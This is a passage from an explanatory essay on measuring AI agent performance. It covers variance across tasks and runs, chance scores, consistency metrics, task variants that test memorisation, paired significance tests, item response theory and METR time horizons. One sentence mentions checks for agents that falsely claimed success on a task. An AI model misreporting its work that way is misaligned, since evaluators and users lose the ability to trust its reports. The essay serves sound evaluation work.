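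√((B + W/n) / N)

B is the variance between tasks, or how much the agent's true success rate differs from one task to another. W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the contribution of both B and W, whereas adding runs of each task reduces only W/n.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, estimated both variances for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran it five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs, and found a B of 0.143 and a W of 0.040. Putting those values into the formula gives these standard errors:

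| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1 | 87 | 4.6 |
| 87 | 5 | 435 | 4.2 |
| 87 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 |
| 435 | 1 | 435 | 2.1 |

Doing five times as many runs on the same tasks barely reduces the error, while doing the same number of runs on new tasks cuts it by more than half. If the 50 faults in the repair test happen to be easy, repeating the test will never reveal that.

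More runs do help with a narrower question, such as which of two agents does better on *these* 87 tasks. Both agents then face the same tasks, so the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from variation between runs. Using the typical variation in their data, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36. The gains of 2 or 3 points that developers often announce after one run could easily be luck.

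Repeated runs can also make an error bar too small. Suppose the repair agent fixes 30 of the 50 faults in all five runs and fails on the other 20 in all five. An evaluator who treats the 250 runs as independent will calculate a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or 3.1 percentage points. But each fault gave the same result every time, so the repeats added no independent evidence, and the correct figure is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 60% score, from 46% to 74%.

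To avoid treating repeated runs of a task as independent, the evaluator can average each task's runs and then count each task once. Statisticians call a standard error calculated this way a clustered standard error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's guide as saying that it can be more than three times as large as the naive standard error, which treats all results as independent.

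### What a guesser would score

A score means little until the evaluator knows the chance score, which is what an agent would get by guessing. On a test of 50 questions with four options each, the chance score is 25%, and luck typically moves a guesser's result about 6 points above or below that.

Suppose an agent scores 40%. A pure guesser would do that well only about once in 70 attempts, so the agent probably knows something. But it may know much less than 40% of the answers. If it knows 10 and guesses the other 40, it will get about 10 of those right and end up with 20 out of 50. When every answer is either known or a blind guess, the share that the agent knows is

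(score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

which here is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

Repeating the questions helps if the agent guesses afresh each time. An agent guessing among four options gets the same question right in all five runs only about once in a thousand times, but it gets at least two runs right 37% of the time, so the rule of two successes is weak protection against lucky guesses. If the agent always prefers the first option, it will be right every time on a quarter of the questions. Shuffling the options will expose that habit, but more runs won't.

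Most agent tasks have no list of answers to choose from, so evaluators can't calculate the chance score in advance. They can measure it by running an agent with no relevant ability, such as Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent.

METR treats widely scattered scores on a single task as a warning sign. Ambiguous instructions can also produce this scatter, because the agent has to guess what they mean. But scattered scores don't prove that the instructions are unclear. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses business software, reports that one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the evaluators reset the software before every run. It attributes this kind of spread to early choices whose effects accumulate, and finds the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications. Somebody has to read the records of the runs to tell an unclear task from an erratic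 agent.

### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after they removed 24 with known errors. For each task they calculated

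(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability index also measures how well a model handles changes in wording and predicts its own failures. It improved only slightly over two years, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

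That seems to contradict McFadyen and colleagues, who found newer models more reliable on five of six benchmarks. This is probably partly because the two measures score failure differently. An old model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect 1 for consistency, while a new model that succeeds three times out of five gets 0.04, although it is clearly better at the task. McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks within a model's reach, so a model can't score well on their measure by failing every time.

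The same problem appears in *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents work out how a circuit functions by experimenting on its pins. Two models each scored about the same in both runs, but only because their scores were close to zero. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 5 of the 18 tasks (27.8%), and on 7 (38.9%) with guidance about the circuit's function, an improvement of only two tasks.

Newer models can be much more reliable than older ones even when the range of problems they can solve is only slightly wider. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker and a stronger model three times each on problems in which the agent must find the cause of a software failure. The share of problems solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model. The share solved in some runs but not others was 7% to 8% for the stronger model, compared with 32% to 36% for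 the weaker one. In one harness, the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single run could have ranked that harness above or below a rival that scored 66% to 71%.

### Doing the same thing twice

Agents may reach the same result by different steps, and Yagubyan (2026) studied those steps in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. Six models, all older than the current ones, did each of 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the model.

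Yagubyan compared each pair of runs by the order in which the agent used its tools and by the share of entered values, such as dates and search terms, that the two runs had in common. For tool order, if one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another checks the calendar before doing the same, the runs differ by one step in three and their similarity is 0.67. Tool order was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, while the values matched less often, at 0.69.

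Tasks where the agent used tools in a stable order had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the others. Stability in the values made no clear difference, since many of the variations were harmless, such as "alice" for "Alice". The result for tool order suggests that an evaluator could spot unreliable tasks without knowing the right answers. But the success rubric required the agent to use certain tools, so part of the link between tool order and success is built into the scoring. A stable order also doesn't guarantee success, because an agent can repeat the same wrong steps every time.

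### Rerunning recorded passes

Sediqin and colleagues asked how many passes on an existing scoreboard would be repeated if the agents tried the tasks again. They took public results for five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each agent had attempted each task five times, and counted the first attempt as the official result. This gave 180 official passes. In 68 of these cases, the same agent failed the same task in at least one of its other four attempts.

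Requiring an agent to repeat a pass in all four further runs is a demanding standard. An agent with a 90% success rate would fail at least one of the four 34% of the time, which is close to the observed 38%. But such an agent would usually fail just one run, whereas these 68 passes held in only about three runs out of five on average. Many of them therefore had close to an even chance of failing. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, and 12 of them every time.

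Choosing tasks because the agent passed them favours lucky runs, much as choosing the best of 20 prompts does. When Sediqin and colleagues reran tasks from Agents' Last Exam, tasks with unstable results scored lower on average if the agent had first passed them and higher if it had first failed them. These changes nearly cancelled out, and no agent's average score over all tasks rose by more than 0.03. A single run can therefore give a fair total score but a misleading list of the tasks the agent can do.

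Further checks tested whether the grader gave the same verdict again, whether the agent had actually worked out its answer, and whether it had falsely claimed success. Of the 180 passes, 76 survived every check. Unstable verdicts ruled out more passes than any other problem.

Five runs are too few to settle which tasks are stable. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through two sets of repeated runs with the same settings. In the first set, 22 of 87 tasks had mixed results. The second set covered 50 of the 87 tasks, and 23 of them had mixed results, when the researchers would have expected about 13.

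### Agents that learn between tasks

This arithmetic assumes that one run has no effect on another. Evaluators can usually arrange that by giving every run a fresh copy of the machine and no memory of earlier attempts. It's also safer to spread the runs over different hours, since Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day.

Luck may affect scores more when an agent keeps notes from earlier tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods by which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and reads them before later ones. Without notes, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points on one set of 180 tasks and by 6.7 on a set of 45. With notes, the spread grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, and it reached 7.8 points on the 180 tasks with one of the methods. The count is only suggestive, because a spread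 estimated from three runs is very uncertain and the 24 comparisons share 12 baselines. But it is plausible that notes widen the spread, because good or bad luck on early tasks changes the notes the agent uses for all later ones.

The order of the tasks mattered too. In the benchmark's own order, which starts with easier tasks, one method raised the average score by 1.5 points. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the method lowered the score by 4.5 points. For an agent like this, the evaluator has to erase the notes and repeat the whole sequence from the start, in several different orders, rather than run each task five times in a row.

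## What does changing the task reveal about the agent?

An evaluator has to change the task to catch an agent that memorised a repair. Repeated runs of the same task can show that an agent was lucky, but an agent that memorised the repair will produce the same correct patch every time.

An evaluator can decide how to change the task by using Harding and Sharadin's two-part test for whether a model is trying. The agent should still succeed after a change that doesn't matter, and it should respond to a change that does. Either part alone is easy to pass. An agent that submits the same leap-year patch whatever it reads will pass the first part, because new wording in the complaint won't affect it. An agent that reacts to every detail will pass the second part by noticing a new fault, but an irrelevant remark may also make it fail.

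*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example. GPT-4 could decode messages with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher common on the internet, but not messages that used a rarer two-place shift. Both ciphers need the same method, and a person would find the two-place shift at least as easy. GPT-4 had apparently learned the 13-place substitution but not the general method.

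### Five kinds of change

Evaluators can change the leap-year task in at least five ways, and each one tests a different explanation of the agent's success.

| What changes | Variant of the leap-year task | What an able agent does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The complaint describes the same late deliveries in other words | Still succeeds | The agent recognised a familiar bug report |
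| Names and numbers | The functions have new names, and delivery takes four days instead of three | Still succeeds | The agent recalled the repair of a program from its training data |
| Irrelevant facts | The complaint adds that the company moved its warehouse in February | Still succeeds | The agent works on whatever the complaint mentions, without tracing the fault |
| Rules | The company uses its own calendar, with a leap day every five years | Writes a different repair | The agent applies the usual leap-year rule without reading the company's |
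| Difficulty | The date passes through three more files before the customer sees it | Succeeds less often, or needs more steps | The agent can repair only faults that lie close to the symptom |

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent games it has never seen, rather than altered versions of familiar tasks. Altered versions have the advantage that the evaluator can compare each one with its original.

How the agent fails is also informative. An agent that puts the ordinary four-year rule into the program with the five-year calendar has probably relied on what it remembers, which is a different problem from running out of tokens while reading the three extra files.

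### Comparing the two versions task by task

Suppose an evaluator writes one variant for each of 100 tasks, and the agent gets one run at every original and every variant.

| | Passes the variant | Fails the variant |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the original** | 65 | 15 |
| **Fails the original** | 3 | 17 |

The score falls from 80% to 68%. To find out whether luck could explain this, the evaluator can ignore the 82 tasks with the same result in both versions and look at the 18 whose result changed. If the new version made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

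2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.008

This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. An evaluator who treated the two versions as unrelated sets of 100 tasks would get a p-value of about 0.05, much weaker evidence from the same runs. That method allows for the chance that one set happened to contain easier tasks, which can't happen when each variant comes from its own original. With the paired method, the 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 20 points.

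Some of the 15 failures were probably due to chance rather than the change to the task, since the agent also passed 3 variants after failing their originals. The evaluator can measure how often results change by chance by running the originals twice, as Liu and Han did when they compared harnesses.

The evaluator also has to write variants of the tasks that the agent failed. Say an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and it passes 80. If the evaluator makes variants of only those 80 tasks and the changes have no effect, the agent will pass about 64 of them. Its score on these tasks will fall from 100% to 80% only because the evaluator picked tasks that the agent had happened to pass.

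Several runs of each version help to separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary randomness. Imagine that the repair agent gets five runs with each of five wordings of the complaint and succeeds in 15 of the 25. If it succeeded every time with three of the wordings and never with the other two, the wording decides the result. If it succeeded in three runs out of five with every wording, the wording doesn't seem to matter and the agent is just unreliable. Cox and colleagues make the same division for factual questions:

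total variation = average variation within a wording + variation between wordings

They regard a large second term as a sign that the model has fitted to particular strings of words instead of their meaning.

### From word problems to whole documents

Mirzadeh and colleagues made this method popular with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 short mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers while keeping the steps of the solution the same. In another version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In *Absurd World* (2026), Albright, Muktadir and colleagues cite the large drops in performance that a single such clause could cause.

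There are good objections to treating the results as evidence that language models recite solutions, as many readers did. New numbers can make a problem harder even if the steps are the same. Shrestha and colleagues later found that models became less accurate when the numbers in a problem fell outside the usual range. An added clause also requires the solver to ignore useless information, which schoolbook problems rarely contain. A solver who tries to use every fact may therefore be following a sensible habit and still be able to do the arithmetic. The results also come from 2024 models, which are long out of date.

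*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to longer texts. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions about each. It also includes ten fictitious versions of every article, in which invented people, places, dates and quantities replace the real ones. A question might ask how many years passed between two events. In the fictitious version, the events have unfamiliar names and different dates, but the answer still comes from subtracting one date from the other.

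An earlier benchmark, CofCA, had also reported lower scores on fictitious material. However, its factual and fictitious questions were different questions, so the fictitious ones may simply have been harder. Tighidet and colleagues paired every question with its own variants to rule this out. They tested nine models, and these are the overall results for five of them:

| Model | Accuracy, real articles | Accuracy, fictitious articles | Drop, points |
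|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, comes from one small model on one kind of question. Overall drops ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, the drops were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, and statistically significant for all nine models. A small drop can still matter when a model scores near the top of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, an increase of more than three quarters.

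Comparing individual answers leads to a similar conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 5.5% of the fictitious versions when it had answered the real question correctly, but it failed the real question only 2.1% of the time when it had answered a fictitious version correctly. The imbalance went in the same direction for all nine models and was clear for seven.

If the models were reciting remembered facts, their wrong answers about the fictitious articles should often be the true answers from the real ones. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers were. The invented names may have kept the models from recalling the real articles, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only the dates and quantities. The share was still only about 2% to 3%. For one model whose training data they could search, they also checked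 whether articles whose names appeared more often in that data had larger drops, and found no clear relationship.

So familiar material helps these models, but the experiment doesn't show how. It does count against the simplest explanation, that a model skips the reasoning and repeats a stored answer. An evaluator can run the same check on the repair agent by looking at the patches it submits for the variants it fails. If those patches differ from the old repair, memory of that repair probably didn't cause the failures.

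Partly changed articles were harder than completely changed ones. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.9% when 80% of the names and numbers were invented, then rose to 92.3% when all of them were. Most of the models tested showed the same dip, but it was small and may be due to chance. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that what a model knows conflicts with what a partly changed article states. For example, someone who reads that a real astronaut flew on an invented date has to deal with a contradiction as well as do the subtraction.

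### When the rules change

Albright and colleagues changed the rules of a penalty shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. Ordinarily, a team gets a point for hitting the net. In one variant it gets the point for missing, and in another the team with the lower score wins. Other changes shouldn't matter, such as awarding teams ice cream instead of points.

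They tested 14 models, with 100 games under each set of rules, and grouped the models by price and by whether each writes out private reasoning before it answers.

| Rules | Five cheap models | Seven expensive models | Two reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Ice cream instead of points | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Points for missing | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |

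Ice cream made no real difference, but awarding points for missing lowered the scores of every group except the reasoning models. The models whose scores fell seem to fall back on the rules of ordinary football.

Each team takes five shots, so the team that hits more also misses fewer, and the new rule reverses the winner of every game except a draw. A model that always applied the ordinary rule would be right only in the draws, which make up about a quarter of the games because every shot in these commentaries is as likely to hit as to miss. A score of 84.6% is far above that. If falling back on the ordinary rule explains the whole drop, the expensive models did so in roughly one game in eight.

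Even that average is misleading, because about half of the fall comes from one model, Gemma 2 27B, which dropped from 81% to 48%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 100% when misses earned points but 78% when the lowest score won. The label "expensive" means little here because most of the models in that group are older.

Changing the prompt format affected scores more than changing the rules. When Albright and colleagues put three solved examples before each question, the expensive models' score on ordinary football fell from 93.7% to 75.3%, twice the drop that reversing the scoring had caused. They don't know why the examples lowered the score. Before attributing a drop to a new rule, an evaluator should find out how much the score varies for unrelated reasons.

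The two reasoning models got every game right without examples, so the test was too easy to reveal anything about them. To learn about a current agent by changing the rules, an evaluator needs a task that the agent still sometimes fails.

### Renamed variables

Memorisation is most worrying in program repair, because models train on enormous amounts of public code. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open coding models, all older than current ones, on 19 sets of tasks. They start from the idea that small changes to memorised material sharply reduce a model's performance. For example, when they asked GPT-4o to continue a Shakespeare poem, its performance collapsed after small random changes to the text, but on a recent news article it declined gradually.

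For tasks that start from code, they renamed more and more of the variables with random names. They measured performance at each level of change and recorded the largest fall between one level and the next:

sensitivity = max over j of (performance at level j − performance at level j + 1)

Sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of 854 real faults in Java programs, and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the other sets of repair tasks. This surprised Djiré and colleagues, because Defects4J has been public since 2014 and many researchers suspect models have memorised it. They suggest the models may really have learned to repair faults of that kind.

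But Djiré and colleagues also give another explanation, which would undo that conclusion. A model that has seen very many slightly different copies of the same program may recognise it even after someone renames the variables, so low sensitivity could be a sign of very thorough memory. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since they accept that it may come from memory or from a gap in the model's knowledge. Because either result could come from memory or from something else, the measure can't settle which, but it can point to tasks that deserve a closer look.

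Because the formula takes the largest of several noisy differences, its result will usually be above zero even if the new names have no effect. The evaluator can estimate the value that noise alone would produce by rerunning the unchanged program the same number of times and applying the same formula.

### Variants for agents

Agents can be sensitive to changes in more places than a model that answers a question, because they also read web pages, error messages and their own notes. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small agent they had trained, built on the model Qwen3-8B. In WebShop, the agent buys a product from a simulated shop to fit a description, and in ALFWorld, it moves objects around a simulated house.

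| Test | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, original instructions | 500 | 76.8% |
| WebShop, paraphrased instructions | 500 | 72.2% |
| WebShop, new combinations of requirements | 446 | 75.8% |
| ALFWorld, original instructions | 134 | 89.6% |
| ALFWorld, paraphrased instructions | 134 | 89.1% |

Three repetitions of each test gave nearly the same score, so chance variation between runs does not explain the 4.6-point drop on WebShop. The drop may understate the effect of rewording, though. The agent's harness includes a program that tracks which requirements the agent has met. Xie and colleagues paraphrased only the instructions that the model reads, while the tracker kept using the original goal. The model could therefore get some of the information it needed without understanding the paraphrase. To test how the whole agent handles new wording, an evaluator would need to give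 the new wording to the harness as well.

Studies of today's strongest agents are only beginning to appear. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests 17 coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by changing the task while the agent is working on it. The evaluators save the state of a run partway through and continue it twice, once unchanged and once with an update that the agent should be able to handle. Both continuations start from the same point, so luck earlier in the run can't explain a difference between them. Agents that succeeded without the update often failed with it.

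For the repair agent, such an update might be a message, halfway through the run, that delivery now takes four days. An agent that can repair the leap-year rule may still carry on with its old plan or throw away a patch that was already correct. *SWE-Shift* requires agents to keep the work that is still valid, which an ordinary test might not check. A failure therefore doesn't show that the first success came from memory, because coping with a change of plan is a further ability. A company whose staff change tasks partway through will want to test for it.

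*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrites the code of 54 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without changing what the code does, making 20 variants of each task. The agent runs with the same settings on the original and its variants. With 20 variants, an evaluator can tell whether the agent has trouble with just one of them or with most. However, the typical rewrite targets only about 7% of the lines, so an agent that remembers the original code might still recognise it.

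### Does sensitivity disappear with mastery?

A drop under new wording may only show that the agent hasn't quite mastered the task, as Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six sets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, which varied such things as the phrasing, stray characters, the examples in the prompt and the temperature. They called a model robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

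Robustness rose with a model's score on a set, which explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the questions. If they had made errors at random at the same rate, they would have done so for only 33% to 54% of the questions.

A model that is more robust than random errors would predict makes its errors consistently on particular questions, but it may not have mastered the set. For example, a model that always answers the same 70 questions out of 100 correctly, and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 30, scores 70% and is perfectly robust. Random errors at that rate would leave it with almost no robust questions.

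The trend also has exceptions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models whose scores were one point apart had robustness of 78% and 56%. The models were open and had no tools, and all the changes were light. The easiest sets are old and public, so Djiré and colleagues' worry about thorough memorization applies to them.

Still, the finding helps distinguish between two explanations for a drop. If a model has been fitted to the original wording, as Cox and colleagues suspect, it should do better with that wording than with the paraphrases. If the question is near the limit of what the model can do, it should fail on the original about as often as on any other version. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no version stood out, which favours the second explanation for their questions. Xie and colleagues' agent did better with WebShop's own instructions than with paraphrases, which favours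 the first, as expected for an agent they had trained on WebShop.

High accuracy doesn't seem to protect models against changes of content in the same way. In the *MemoReason* results, the drop didn't shrink as scores rose, and the most accurate model had one of the larger drops. An evaluator whose agent repairs 97% of the faults can probably worry less about how the complaints are phrased, but should still test it on programs from an unfamiliar company.

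### When a drop doesn't mean memory

An evaluator has to rule out several more ordinary explanations for a lower score on the variants before accepting the common conclusion that the agent "only memorised" the originals.

The variant may be harder than the original. Programmers choose names like `delivery_date` to show what a variable holds, so replacing them with random strings removes information useful for the repair. Djiré and colleagues intended their changes to be ones that a person would ignore, but most programmers would notice meaningless names throughout a file and work more slowly. Using new names that are just as informative, such as `arrival_day`, would test memory without removing that information.

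The variant may be unclear. A paraphrase of "orders placed on 29 February arrive late" might leave out whether the order or the delivery falls on that day. The agent then has to guess, so a failure reveals little about its ability to repair programs.

The grader may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator forgot to update the correct answer in 8 of the 100 variants in the paired comparison, so that no correct repair of those variants can pass. An agent that would otherwise pass 80% of those 8 would lose 6.4 points, more than half of the 12-point drop.

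People may do worse on the variants too. A reader who knows the history of the Apollo programme may find questions about it easier than questions about an invented space agency, but that wouldn't mean the reader can't subtract dates. Albright and colleagues describe their football games as trivial for people but report no test with people. I expect most people would do well, but occasionally slip and award a point for a goal. If people's scores drop as much as the agent's, the drop isn't evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

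If an agent writes the old repair into a program with a different fault, it almost certainly relied on memory. If the agent had failed because the new task was harder, its repair would be unfinished or mistaken, and if the task had been unclear, it would have repaired the wrong thing.

### Making a sound variant

Most of the work in changing a task is checking the answers. Tighidet and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft their templates, questions and answers, and 15 people reviewed them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction. The job took about 200 hours, and a later audit still found 15 faulty questions. For a coding task, the evaluator can write a correct repair for each variant and confirm that the grader accepts it. If the fault has moved, the evaluator can also confirm that the grader rejects the old repair.

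The changed task should match the original in difficulty as closely as possible. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for every article so that parts still add up to their total, events stay in order and new numbers stay close to the old ones. They also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify a real person even under a different name. Making several variants of each task helps to find faulty ones. If agents built on unrelated models all fail one variant but pass the others, that variant is probably faulty.

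People should then try the variants, ideally people who haven't seen the originals. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark that OpenAI had criticised, shows how much work this can take. Its developers repaired or withdrew 480 of the 731 tasks, and for every instruction they rewrote, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the project. The top score is 99.4% on the new version's 642 tasks, compared with 80.3% on the old version. Newer agents probably account for part of the rise, but an evaluator who had attributed all the earlier failures to lack of ability would have been badly wrong.

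Like any other task, variants become less useful as tests once they are public. A template or a program that generates new versions makes them easier to replace. But developers can still train on a published template, and a model may then learn to handle little beyond that template, so templates also need replacing from time to time.

Finally, the evaluator must decide how many variants to make of each task. Twenty versions of the same fault aren't twenty independent tasks, for the same reason that repeated runs aren't. With 500 runs, the evaluator could test 250 faults in two versions each or 25 faults in twenty versions each. Testing more faults gives a better estimate of how much the agent's score falls across faults in general, while testing more versions of each fault is more useful for finding out which changes lower the score.

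## How are task results turned into a statement about ability?

Running fair tasks and their variants several times gives an evaluator a large table of passes and failures. Most evaluators reduce this table to an average. An average is easy to calculate and compare, but two agents with the same average can have very different abilities.

Suppose the 50 faults in the repair test differ in whether they sit in one file or run through many, and in whether the program uses the ordinary calendar or one that the company made up. Agent A can't trace a fault through many files, and agent B can't work with an unfamiliar calendar.

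| Type of fault | Faults in the test | Agent A repairs | Agent B repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file, ordinary calendar | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Many files, ordinary calendar | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One file, company calendar | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Many files, company calendar | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **30** | **30** |

Both agents score 60%, but a company with small programs and its own calendar can expect A to repair every fault and B to repair none. The tie also depends on the mix of tasks. If the evaluator replaces ten of the easiest faults with ten more of the kind in the second row, A drops to 40% and B stays at 60%.

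Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare inferring ability from task results to the high jump. If an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three. An 85% success rate across all attempts is much less useful if we don't know the heights of the bars.

An average also rests on a theory, even if the evaluator never mentions one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify it as classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century:

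observed score = true score + random error

The errors must average to zero and be unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption because wording, settings and context shift their scores in systematic ways that averaging doesn't remove.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

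P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its success rate rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. The evaluator doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them from a table of many agents' passes and failures by finding the values that make those results most probable.

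*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive computer security, fits this model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the rest. On a task one unit harder, these chances fall to about 55%, 37% and 21%. The model also places 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent, so the benchmark still has room for better agents.

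Item response theory can also compare agents that attempted different tasks, and it can shorten a test by choosing tasks whose difficulty is close to an agent's estimated ability. Jo and Wilson tried the method on seven small open models. It mostly ranked the models in the same order as their average scores did, but with fewer questions it separated some models that the averages couldn't.

However, the Rasch model can't distinguish agents A and B. When two agents attempt the same tasks, their estimated abilities depend only on how many they solve, so both get the same θ. More elaborate versions allow several abilities and let each task depend on them to different degrees:

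P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how much the task depends on each ability. This version could separate A from B, but the evaluator needs results from many agents with different strengths to estimate so many numbers.

The estimates also depend on which agents took the test. Suppose the evaluator adds eight agents that resemble B. The one-file faults with a company calendar now look very difficult because only A can repair them, while the many-file faults with an ordinary calendar look easy because nine of the ten agents can. If the eight new agents resemble A instead, the two difficulties swap, even though the faults, A and B are unchanged. Voudouris and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, because a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested.

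### Success against human working time

METR avoids that problem by measuring difficulty outside the AI results. For its time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the difficulty of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR then fits this curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

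Say an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. This requires

0.6 × log₂(60 / t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

so log₂(60 / t) is about 2.3, and t is about 12 minutes. The same curve predicts that the agent will complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. A company that needs dependable work should therefore look at the slope as well as the headline figure.

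A time horizon of an hour refers to tasks that take a human an hour, though an agent may finish them in five minutes. METR (2026) lists as a common misreading the idea that the agent can work alone for an hour.

Fitting the curve assumes that an agent's failures are related to task length. Suppose people need half an hour to repair each one-file fault and four hours to repair each many-file fault. Agent A repairs all the short faults and none of the long ones, so its horizon is somewhere between half an hour and four hours. Agent B repairs 67% of the short faults and 50% of the long ones, which gives it a 50% horizon of four hours. But B fails on every half-hour fault that involves a company calendar. Its horizon reflects how many of these faults are in each group, not a limit on task length. One warning sign is the very shallow slope of B's curve, which puts its 80% horizon at under four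 minutes.

### How firm are the estimates?

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, only 5 of which take people 16 hours or longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models have already reached that range, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated.

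The task lengths are uncertain too. METR has several people attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for long tasks, as only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much such choices matter for recent models:

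| Source of uncertainty | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the fitted curve | Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% |
| Errors in the task lengths | Correcting them might lower the 50% horizon by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
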